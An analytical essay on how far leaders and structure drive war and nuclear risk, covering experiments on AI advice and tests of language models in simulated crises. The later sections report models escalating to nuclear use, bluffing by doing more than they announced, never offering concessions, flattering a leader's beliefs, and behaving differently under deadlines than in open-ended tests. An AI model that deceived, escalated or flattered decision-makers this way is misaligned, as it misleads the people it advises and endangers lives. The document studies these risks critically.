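Analysts seriously disagree about how much Putin himself was responsible for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that NATO's expansion towards Russia would have provoked any Russian leader. His critics reply that Ukraine was not close to joining NATO in 2022 and that Putin had written at length about Ukrainians and Russians being one people. Russian hostility to NATO was much older than the invasion, so it does not explain the timing well. The attempt to take the whole country in days looks more like Putin's own error.

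### What surviving crises can show

None of the nuclear crises ended in nuclear war, and historians would have had much more trouble studying one that did. Suppose that three crises, those of 1962, 1983 and 1995, each had the same independent chance *p* of causing a nuclear war. The chance of surviving all three would then be

(1 − p)³.

If each of the three crises had a 50 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the world would still have had a one in eight chance of surviving them all. By the usual 95 per cent standard, three peaceful endings rule out only a risk above about 63 per cent per crisis, and they are also consistent with a risk of one in a thousand. Three cases are therefore too few to estimate the risk with any precision, and historians have to rely on the details of each case, which come largely from people recalling frightening events decades later.

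It is also hard to know whether individuals made these crises safer on balance. On B-59, one officer called for the nuclear torpedo and another talked him out of it. Khrushchev caused the crisis that he later helped end. People are also more likely to retell stories about one calm person than stories about dull procedures. If Petrov had confirmed the attack, a general might have noticed the empty radar screens and decided not to escalate, and few people would have heard of that general.

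### What happens when a leader dies

The ideal test of whether leaders matter would be to replace some of them at random. *Hit or Miss?*, by the economists Jones and Olken (2009), comes close by comparing assassination attempts that killed a national leader with attempts that failed. Once an assassin has fired the gun or set off the bomb, luck largely decides whether the target dies. In 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded there, because bad weather had forced him to take a train instead of a plane.

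In a 2007 working paper, Jones and Olken list 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. The assassins used their weapons in 251 of these attempts, and 59 leaders died. The countries where the leader died were much like those where the leader survived, differing slightly in population but not clearly in democracy, recent wars or the leader's age. The comparison allowed for the type of weapon, since guns killed their targets about 30 per cent of the time and bombs only 7 per cent.

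Jones and Olken compared each country's involvement in war in the year before an assassination attempt with the year after it. A leader's death made no detectable difference to whether a new war began. It may have reduced the chance that a major war already under way would continue, by 25 percentage points, but this result was only marginally significant and disappeared when the analysis was limited to the years after 1945. In smaller conflicts, a leader's death appeared to raise the chance that the fighting would intensify, by 33 percentage points, but this evidence was also fairly weak.

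The finding about new wars is the most relevant one here, but it supports only limited conclusions. If new wars normally followed 6 per cent of attempts, and killing the leader halved that chance, the expected number of new wars among 59 deaths would fall from about three and a half to fewer than two. That difference would be too small to distinguish reliably from chance. The comparison also combines civil wars with wars between states, and very few of the leaders commanded nuclear weapons.

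The study also measures the effect of replacing a leader, not the effect of a leader's decision. A successor may share the dead leader's advisers and enemies. Jones and Olken do find that a country's institutions can depend heavily on one person. The death of an autocrat raised the chance of a move to democracy by 13 percentage points, while the death of a democratic leader made no difference.

### Soldiers, rebels and strongmen

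Another approach is to study which kinds of leader start conflicts. In *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders* (2012), a draft of an article published in 2014, Horowitz and Stam collected the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state who governed between 1875 and 2004. They then looked at which leaders began militarised disputes, which range from threats and shows of force to war.

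Among leaders who had served in the armed forces, those who had not seen combat were the most worrying. Horowitz and Stam suggest that such people are comfortable with force but have not experienced the harm it causes. Their examples include Kaiser Wilhelm II and George W. Bush. Before any adjustment, these leaders started disputes in 24 per cent of the observations, which were mostly single years in office, compared with 14 per cent for leaders with no military service. After adjusting for the country's power, its type of government and recent challenges from other states, Horowitz and Stam estimate that service without combat raised the probability of starting a dispute by 55 per cent. They give an increase of 58 per cent for former rebels. For service without combat, the coefficient in their main table implies a slightly smaller effect, about 46 per cent higher odds.

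Combat experience by itself made no clear difference. But in highly autocratic states, leaders who had seen combat were more likely to start disputes, perhaps because such states promote people who are unusually willing to use violence. *The Experiences That Matter I*, a chapter of a later book by Horowitz, Stam and Ellis (2015), also examines age and education. More educated leaders were no more peaceful.

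Countries might choose soldiers as leaders because they expect trouble, in which case the danger would explain both the leader and the dispute. Horowitz and Stam tried to allow for this by controlling for, among other things, whether another state had challenged the country in the previous five years. Their result held, but controls cannot capture everything a country knows about its neighbours. The effect is also an average, so it would be a poor guide to what any one president would do in a crisis.

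Jessica Weeks, a political scientist, studied dictators' freedom of action rather than their pasts. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), she sorted dictatorships by whether insiders could punish the leader and whether those insiders were soldiers or civilians. In a personalist regime, nobody can reliably restrain or remove the ruler. Weeks argues that such regimes also tend to bring ambitious and violent people to power. She found large differences among dictatorships in how often they started disputes. Personalist regimes and military juntas were more belligerent than democracies, but dictatorships in which a strong civilian elite could hold the leader to account were not.

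The link between military rule and starting disputes has not held up well. In *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, Kim (2016) argues that generals tend to take power in countries with hostile neighbours and disputed borders, which would be more likely to fight under any government. When Kim accounted for territorial rivalries, the link disappeared. The result for personalist rule held up better. Kim found that regimes under a single civilian strongman were the most belligerent and monarchies the most peaceful.

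This is probably the best statistical evidence that concentrated power is dangerous, but it concerns dictatorships, and disputes that mostly kill few people. An American president has sole authority over nuclear weapons but not over Congress, the courts or the next election. Those restraints would not have time to operate in a launch decision that takes ten minutes.

### Whether large wars have become rarer

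Great powers have not fought a full-scale war against each other since American and Chinese troops fought in Korea in the early 1950s. Many people conclude that something fundamental changed after 1945. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) tested that idea on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

The test uses a model that the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the mid-twentieth century. In it, new wars begin at a constant average rate, which is one every 1.91 years in these data. Their sizes follow a power law, so the probability of a war with *x* battle deaths is proportional to x^−α. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, estimates that α is about 1.53 for wars with more than 7,000 battle deaths. With this value, about 30 per cent of the wars that exceed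 any given size above 7,000 deaths also exceed ten times that size.

Clauset counted a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. The drop could be due to chance. When he simulated history many times with unchanging rules, 62 per cent of the simulations contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful.

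The 62 per cent is high partly because the calm could fall anywhere in the simulated history, whereas people who believe in the "long peace" have a particular period in mind. At a constant rate, 24 large wars in 181 years would mean an average of about 8.5 in any given 64 years, and five or fewer about 15 per cent of the time. The evidence that the rate changed is therefore somewhat stronger than the 62 per cent suggests, though still not strong.

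The data may be too limited to show whether the world has become safer. Clauset calculates that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another century before it could be clearly distinguished from chance. In an interview with Nautilus, he gave a range of 100 to 140 years and said that a model with information about who was fighting and why might shorten that. The Russian invasion of Ukraine has since added another war far above his threshold.

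If nothing has changed, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, about 16.6 million, is 43 per cent per century. A short calculation gives almost the same answer. About 52 wars start in a century, and one of the 95 in the data was that large, so the chance of at least one is

1 − (94/95)⁵² ≈ 42 per cent.

The estimate is less precise than it looks because it rests so heavily on a single event. It also leaves out civilian deaths and includes no war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so it can't be used as an estimate of the chance of nuclear war.

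The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion about large wars in his 2019 book *Only the Dead*. *Trends in International Warfare*, a summary of his research group's work, describes extremely lethal wars as no less likely now than in the 1930s. Braumoeller told the Mershon Center at Ohio State University that any apparent decline could be luck. *Is War Less Deadly?*, an online chapter that reworks his analysis with different data, puts warlike behaviour in recent decades at about the historical average.

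A book note from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) accepts that states have not steadily become less likely to start conflicts since 1816, but criticizes Braumoeller for attacking a position few people hold. Steven Pinker, his main target, described an uneven decline, mostly after 1945, which a change in circumstances could reverse. Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. In *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, van Weezel (2020) stresses that wars have not become more severe even though the population has grown enormously, so the average person's risk of dying in battle has fallen. Clauset objects that dividing by population nearly always produces a decline, because there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. The absolute number of deaths is more useful for judging whether a great-power war might kill many millions.

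A constant worldwide rate also hides differences between pairs of countries. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) examines the gaps between conflicts within each pair from the early nineteenth century to 2014. These gaps also follow a power law, so conflicts come in clusters separated by long quiet periods. This need not contradict Clauset, since many irregular sequences of conflicts can add up to a fairly steady total. But it means the worldwide average is weak evidence about the United States and China in particular.

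*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) examines how wars become large, using yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 and dividing each year's deaths by the previous year's. A tenfold or even hundredfold increase was about as likely as an equally large fall. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but wars between states showed no such tendency. In simulations, wars did not become as deadly as the worst real ones unless they could escalate. A leader's decisions during a war could therefore matter as much as the decision to start it. The evidence on wars between states is thin, because the data include only 22 of them and only 18 have usable year-to-year changes.

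### Leaders or structure

Many scholars of international relations think that rivalry and the balance of power matter more than the people in charge. In Fearon's and Powell's models of preventive war, for example, a declining state fears a rising one whoever governs it. The assassination results fit this view, because removing a leader did not noticeably change whether a new war began. Kim's finding that military regimes seemed aggressive mainly because of where they were fits it too. Clauset found that the rate of war stayed steady through two centuries of changing leaders. According to the University of Colorado Boulder (2018), he accepts that individuals shape particular events but thinks the international system limits their long-term influence.

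In Horowitz and Stam's regression, a country's odds of starting a dispute were 46 per cent higher if its leader had served in the military but not seen combat, and 66 per cent higher if another state had challenged it in the past five years. A country with a tenth of the world's military and industrial capability had about 2.6 times the odds of a country with almost none. In this rough comparison, circumstances look more important than a leader's military service without combat. But the comparison probably understates the role of individual leaders, because temperament and beliefs are much harder to measure than a service record.

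The two views are also less opposed than they seem. Suppose that rivalry produces a severe nuclear crisis once every 20 years on average, and that 1 per cent of these crises become nuclear wars under a cautious leader and 20 per cent under a reckless one. The yearly risk of nuclear war is then 0.05 per cent under the cautious leader and 1 per cent under the reckless one. The choice of leader changes the risk twentyfold, and halving the number of crises halves it under either leader. But the two leaders would differ only in a crisis, about one year in 20, so a study that averaged over all years could easily miss most of the difference between them.

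To separate a leader's influence from that of the rivalry, researchers would need cases where the leader changed but the rivalry stayed the same. Sudden deaths and very close elections come nearest to this. If leaders matter most, the frequency of threats and alerts should change sharply when a new one takes over, but if structure matters most, it should follow shifts in military strength and territorial disputes, whoever is in office. Joseph Stalin's death in March 1953 is ambiguous evidence for the influence of leaders. The armistice in Korea followed in July after two years of talks, but by then both sides were exhausted and had settled most of the terms, so the war might have ended that year anyway.

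Records of what advisers recommended can also help, because they show what other people would have done with the same information. In 1962 the Joint Chiefs recommended bombing Cuba, which is good evidence that it mattered who was president, at least for the first move. It is weaker evidence about a false alarm, where the adviser and the president would both be relying on the same warning display. Statistical studies have very few cases to use, because the United States has had only 14 presidents since 1945, and few of them faced a crisis in which nuclear war seemed close.

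## Experiments on how people respond to machine advice and automated threats

No past nuclear crisis involved modern AI, so researchers have asked volunteers to respond to fictional crises that do. Some experiments test whether people give in more readily when a machine controls the enemy's weapons. Others test whether people follow a machine's advice when it is wrong.

### Threats that leave something to chance

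A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described a way round this problem. A leader who would never start a nuclear war on purpose can still take steps that make an accidental one more likely, and the enemy may give way before the danger grows. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance", and using such threats is known as brinkmanship.

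*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells Thomas Schelling's example of two mountain climbers roped together. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump, since both would die. But if one edges towards the drop, a fatal slip becomes more likely, and the other may give in.

The risk does not have to be large. Let V be what the threatened country gains by ignoring the threat, D the damage it would suffer in a nuclear attack, and p the chance that ignoring the threat leads to one. The country should give way if

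p·D > V.

If V is 10 and D is 1,000, a risk of just over 1 per cent is enough. But the country making the threat runs much the same risk itself.

Handing the launch decision to a machine could make a threat to launch easier to believe. A human leader can back out at the last moment, and the enemy knows it. A computer would not hesitate, even if launching were suicidal, unless it had been programmed to. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) compares this to a game of chicken in which two drivers race towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the car. That works only if the other driver sees it happen and doesn't suspect a spare wheel. A government could likewise announce that it had switched on an automatic system but secretly keep an override.

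### A machine's threat compared with Putin's

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in Britain. Their scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

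Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, and said whether they would support crossing it. Members of the public each read one version. Only 117 Members of Parliament took part, so each read both versions, in random order. Schwartz and Horowitz registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to fit a theory to the results afterwards.

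The table gives the effect of the automated threat compared with the one under Putin's control.

| | 800 adults, September 2023 | About 1,060 adults, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39 per cent for both) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
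| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The MPs thought nuclear use equally likely under either threat, yet fewer of them would defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz guess that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate for the automated system, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Another guess is that backing down might be easier to justify to voters if MPs could point to something unprecedented.

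The result for MPs is also fragile. The nine-point difference among 117 MPs amounts to about ten people. Each MP read both versions and could see what the researchers were comparing, so some may have felt they ought to give different answers. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that supports this kind of design despite that concern. In a summary for War on the Rocks, a military affairs website, they write that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but both claims are true only of the first public sample.

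Some of the effect on the public may come from the wording. The automated system would react to any NATO missile launch it detected, or even to the deployment of strike aircraft, while the other threat concerns attacks on Russian forces in Estonia. A careful reader could therefore see more ways for the automated threat to end in disaster, even if the machine worked perfectly. Participants in the first study also read an explicit statement that a computer would make the final decision. When Schwartz and Horowitz removed that statement for the second study, the public still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer significant.

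Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automated threats to backfire by making the British public favour more military spending. They did not ask the MPs about spending. Automated threats did not significantly raise public support for spending compared with a threat under Putin's control. According to the 2025 draft, however, support was higher after an automated threat than after a vague one that did not explicitly mention nuclear use.

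Many people did not give way even to the automated threat. Support for crossing Putin's line was between 42 and 47 per cent in the first study, perhaps because Britain has promised to defend Estonia. People might give way more easily over a place with no such guarantee, but less easily in a real crisis, where intelligence agencies could disagree about whether the system was switched on. MPs would also hear from ministers, generals and allies, and few MPs would have any direct part in the decision.

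### Players who automated their own weapons

The British experiments tested people who were being threatened. A series of crisis games designed by Jacquelyn Schneider, now at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, gives some evidence about whether a government would give up control of its own weapons. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on 580 players in 115 teams, who played in eleven locations, including the US Naval War College, Norway and Argentina.

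Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbour had seized a disputed region. In a second, more severe scenario, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first. Some teams learned that they could hack the neighbour's nuclear command system to prevent a launch. Others learned that the neighbour could do this to them, that both sides could, or that neither could. The games involved hacking rather than AI, but a leader who fears losing control of the arsenal faces a similar problem whatever the cause.

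No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 per cent did, all of which could hack the enemy. The rate was 21 per cent among teams that could hack without being vulnerable themselves, and 11 per cent among teams in the same position as their enemy. These percentages represent about ten teams at most, so the difference between 21 and 11 per cent could easily be chance. It is more striking that no team without the hack used nuclear weapons.

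Fear of being hacked mostly made players cautious. Some doubted that their own weapons would work, which gave them a reason to avoid a nuclear confrontation. But many teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by giving launch authority to lower-level commanders or automating it. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces" as a warning to the enemy. Another authorized junior commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful hack of the command system, even if no nuclear weapon had exploded, and decided to tell the enemy so. These players came up with something close to Schelling's threat on their own, though they wanted to deter an attack rather than seize territory.

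Players also trusted their own technology more than the enemy's. The instructions described the hack in almost the same uncertain terms whichever side had it, but teams that had it usually used it. In the second scenario, just over 30 per cent of the teams without it included it in their plans anyway. Leaders might be just as confident in software that appeared to have found every enemy submarine.

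The low rate of nuclear use is less reassuring for countries where one person decides. A player in Schneider's game wrote of being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for wanting to use the nuclear arsenal. The game is therefore better evidence about a cabinet than about a president with sole authority. A version in which one player could ignore the rest would be a useful comparison.

It is hard to know how far to trust the decisions of players who know that nobody will die. Schneider said in an interview with the Hoover Institution that a wargame needs human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. The consequences in this game were limited, because no opponent answered the teams' plans and the second scenario was the same whatever they had done in the first. That made the teams easy to compare, but no player saw a plan go wrong. Schelling recalled that participants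 in such games could come to feel the crisis was real, but three hours in a conference room can't reproduce the exhaustion of Savitsky's crew on B-59.

Schneider's later series, *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023*, was designed to test how the structure of early-warning networks affects nuclear stability. This question is closer to the problem of AI in warning systems, where a leader has to decide whether to believe the network's reports.

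### Aircraft, algorithms and a ten-second limit

Leaders and officers are much more likely to encounter AI as a source of advice than as a system that launches missiles. Accidents with older military systems show that people can trust such advice too much or too little. In 2003, two accidents involving American Patriot air-defence batteries killed three people, partly because an automated system misidentified aircraft and its operators tended to rely on the automatic settings. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake in 1988. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification and shot the plane down.

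Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults for both kinds of error, a thousand in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. A supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then usually recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The instructions described this adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in training. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

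People with a moderate background in AI were the most easily swayed. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that they changed their answer after AI advice 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge, familiarity and experience, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. Self-confidence also mattered, as people who had identified every aircraft correctly in five practice rounds changed their answers less often than people who had got them all wrong.

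The curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean worse judgement. The average participant identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. There is also little data at the top of the scale, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

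### West Point cadets

Soldiers might behave differently from the public, because they are better trained or because they are used to following a system's instructions. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

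Kahn and colleagues' main comparison used only the easier pictures, which participants could identify by looking carefully. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials with an AI adviser, including those where the advice was right, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

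The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when an adviser had been properly tested as when it had not, while testing made almost no difference to the matched civilians' answers. But both groups kept their own answer despite correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. Some may have distrusted the machine, while others may have been sure of themselves.

Training could plausibly explain the cadets' advantage, but this comparison can't establish that it does. The cadets were much better at the task before they received any advice, scoring 77 per cent in practice compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. They also took the test three years later, when AI tools were far more familiar. All of them were studying in one country, while the civilians came from nine. The statistical adjustment accounts for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but not for every other difference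 between people who choose a military career and those who don't. A better test would randomly assign some cadets to the training and compare them with the rest.

A 22-year-old cadet is also far junior to the people who would advise a president. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed more senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, in which participants judge descriptions whose features vary at random, to find out what made them trust AI in strategic decisions. Their trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. This is encouraging, but the experiment measured only what officers say they would trust. An officer who insists on human oversight in a survey may still accept the machine's answer when tired and under pressure from a general to respond quickly.

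### When a reliable system raises a rare alarm

The aircraft test probably understates the danger of automation bias in a warning centre, because people have less reason to check a system with a good record. The test's AI adviser was wrong about half the time, whereas a system in military service should nearly always be right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied.

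Nuclear warning is an extreme case, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that a system would detect any attack but also raises a false alarm once every ten years on average, and that the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand per year. Its operators would see it work correctly for thousands of days in a row. Yet when an alarm came, the chance that it was real would be only about

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.1) ≈ 1 per cent.

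If a severe crisis made an attack as likely as a false alarm, a warning would have a 50 per cent chance of being real. An officer would need to weigh the political situation as well as the machine's record within minutes. Petrov distrusted his satellite system in 1983 partly because it was new. A successor might have watched an AI system perform perfectly for a decade, and so lack that reason for doubt.

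Ten quick rounds with pictures of aircraft cannot recreate that experience. Researchers could get closer by letting duty officers work with a system for several weeks before it made its first serious mistake. The officers would have to believe the system was real, at least within the exercise, and the researchers would have to prevent anyone outside the exercise from mistaking it for a real system.

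### Advice that agrees with the leader

AI can also mislead leaders by reinforcing what they already believe. Language models often tell users what they seem to want to hear, a tendency known as sycophancy. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that compliant AI assistants could strengthen the biases of leaders and military planners, with the person and the machine each reinforcing the other's mistakes. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) imagine an AI adviser at a meeting of the US National Security Council. One of their concerns is its effect on groupthink, the tendency of a close group to suppress doubts. Neither piece reports experimental results.

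A simple calculation shows why agreement can be dangerous. Suppose a president thinks it 60 per cent likely that an enemy is preparing to attack, and asks an independent adviser who judges such questions correctly 80 per cent of the time. If the adviser agrees, the president should become more confident, with the probability rising to

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 86 per cent.

But if the adviser would have agreed with whatever the president thought, its answer contains no information and the probability should stay at 60 per cent. A president who mistook this adviser for an independent one would overestimate the probability of an attack by 26 percentage points, and might order an alert that the enemy then had to respond to.

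The aircraft experiments could not have detected this problem, because they measured whether people changed their answers. A participant who called an aircraft hostile and heard the AI agree had no reason to change that answer, even if they became much more confident in it. To study agreeable advice, researchers would have to ask people how sure they were before and after hearing it, and record whether they still looked for evidence against their view. The effect might be larger for leaders than for students or cadets, since leaders are used to subordinates agreeing with them.

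The article in Small Wars Journal proposes using AI as a "Chief Skeptic" that challenges plans. This might have helped on the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, when most of Kennedy's advisers leaned towards bombing. But a machine that objected to every plan would be no more informative than one that agreed with every plan, and a busy president would soon ignore it. It would have to object more often to bad plans than to good ones, which requires good judgement. The leader would also have to want to hear the objections. A leader like Putin, who publicly corrected his own intelligence chief, could change an AI assistant's settings without anyone noticing.

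## Tests of language models in simulated crises

An AI adviser could also suggest something the leader had not considered, such as a nuclear threat. To find out how often that might happen, researchers have put language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, into fictional crises. Kenneth Payne of King's College London said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that no one is giving chatbots control of nuclear missiles, but that strategists already use models for advice. He expects them to do so more.

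*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) gives the example of a staff officer who feeds a model recent data on Russian troop movements and asks how to deter an attack. The officer's commander would still make the decision, but might choose from a list of options that the model had largely written.

### The first tests

*Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in simulated crises. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight fictional countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated most, and it was the only model that had not been trained to give answers that people rate highly.

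Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their answers shifted when the scenario changed.

Those models are now several generations old, but researchers still use the methods. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) extends Rivera and colleagues' approach to legal and moral risks, because an AI adviser could recommend an attack that is unlawful but does not escalate a war.

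### Payne's crisis game

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the best-known recent test. In it, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had far more nuclear warheads and the other a much larger army, roughly like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

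On each turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and separately chose what it would actually do, so it could bluff. Both countries moved at the same time. The 30 options ran from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers Payne used to score them.

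Payne also added accidents. Once a country took any nuclear step, even announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace its move with one up to three steps higher. Only that country knew the move was an accident, so its rival had to guess the intention behind it.

The table gives the share of games in which each model reached or exceeded a given level. Each model has 14 results because a game against itself counts twice.

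| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games, a figure that newspapers highlighted. It probably exaggerates how often the models fired nuclear weapons. Payne counts every option from limited nuclear use upwards, including two threats to destroy cities, so a game could be included in the 95 per cent without a nuclear explosion. Each side also had many chances per game to cross the threshold. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on LessWrong, even the most aggressive model chose options at this level in no more than 11 per cent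 of its moves.

Only three games reached strategic nuclear war, two of them by accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one and several tactical strikes in the other, but the accident rule turned both into all-out attacks. In the third game, Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war after it had been briefed that the enemy might launch within hours and that only decisive nuclear action could succeed.

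The LessWrong post objects that accidents in this game could only make things worse. In a real crisis, confusion can also prevent an attack, as the blocked stairway on the submarine B-59 may have done. The rule also makes the models hard to compare. Claude never reached strategic nuclear war, but it often threatened a strategic strike, and an accidental escalation of two steps from there would have started that war.

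### Bluffs and misread rivals

Because the simulation separated announcements from actions, Payne could measure deception. When the stakes were low, Claude did roughly what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. At the middle levels, which ran from a demonstration explosion to a limited nuclear strike, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Its rivals could see this record but failed to adjust.

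The models' forecasts are more relevant to their use as advisers. In one game, Claude was close to victory with two turns left and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that its rival's empty threats might be hiding a real attack, but still forecast that the rival would hold back. An intelligence officer who read only the forecast would have missed that warning.

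Across 268 nuclear moves, the rival model responded with a less aggressive move only 25 per cent of the time. Schelling's theory of brinkmanship depends on the threatened side eventually giving way, which these models mostly did not do.

The outcome also depended heavily on which models were playing. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, Claude and Gemini threatened strategic strikes within 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the same scenario, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Two governments with different AI advisers might therefore read the same crisis very differently.

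### What a deadline changed

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side holding more territory won. Excluding games between copies of the same model, Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of eight with one.

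These are very few games. Given each model's overall record, a split at least this lopsided in the same direction would happen by chance about 3 per cent of the time. The two results are linked, because three of Claude's four losses under a deadline were against GPT-5.2.

GPT-5.2's moves are stronger evidence of a change. Without a deadline, it typically went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it typically went as far as threatening a strategic strike, and it crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in all eight games. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", used a nuclear weapon and won.

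Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's training made it reluctant to escalate but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. He acknowledges that an outsider cannot prove this explanation. A company that tested the model only in open-ended crises would have thought it much safer than it was in crises with a deadline.

The deadline may not have been the cause, though. The games with deadlines also had more alarming stories, including an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government. The briefing for the overthrow story included the line "all options must be considered". Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. A cleaner test would be to run each story with and without a deadline.

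Deadlines also created an artificial reason to attack, because a country could use nuclear weapons on the last turn without facing retaliation. A real leader would have to face the consequences. Deadlines can't fully explain the models' behavior, though, since half of the games with deadlines ended more than two turns early.

The deadline in Payne's game resembles the situation that leads to preventive war more than the few minutes a president might have after a missile warning. The losing side expects no later chance, but a model does not panic, and the deadline did not make it answer faster.

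### Why no model conceded

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest move the models made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of moves. When the models became less aggressive, they reduced the violence without conceding anything.

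Payne calls this "somewhat alarming", and it would be a serious fault in an adviser, because a leader who relied on a model that never listed concessions could miss the best way out of a crisis. Kennedy and Khrushchev, for example, both made concessions to end the Cuban missile crisis.

But the rules made concessions a poor choice. The side with the more aggressive move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves. On Payne's scale, a full conventional assault scores 80, returning to the start line scores 0 and proposing a ceasefire scores −15. A country facing an assault would therefore lose more territory by proposing a ceasefire, a gap of 95, than by returning to the start line, a gap of 80. The scoring gave no credit for peace or for lives saved. The players also had no way to agree on a trade, such as the 1962 deal to remove American missiles from Turkey.

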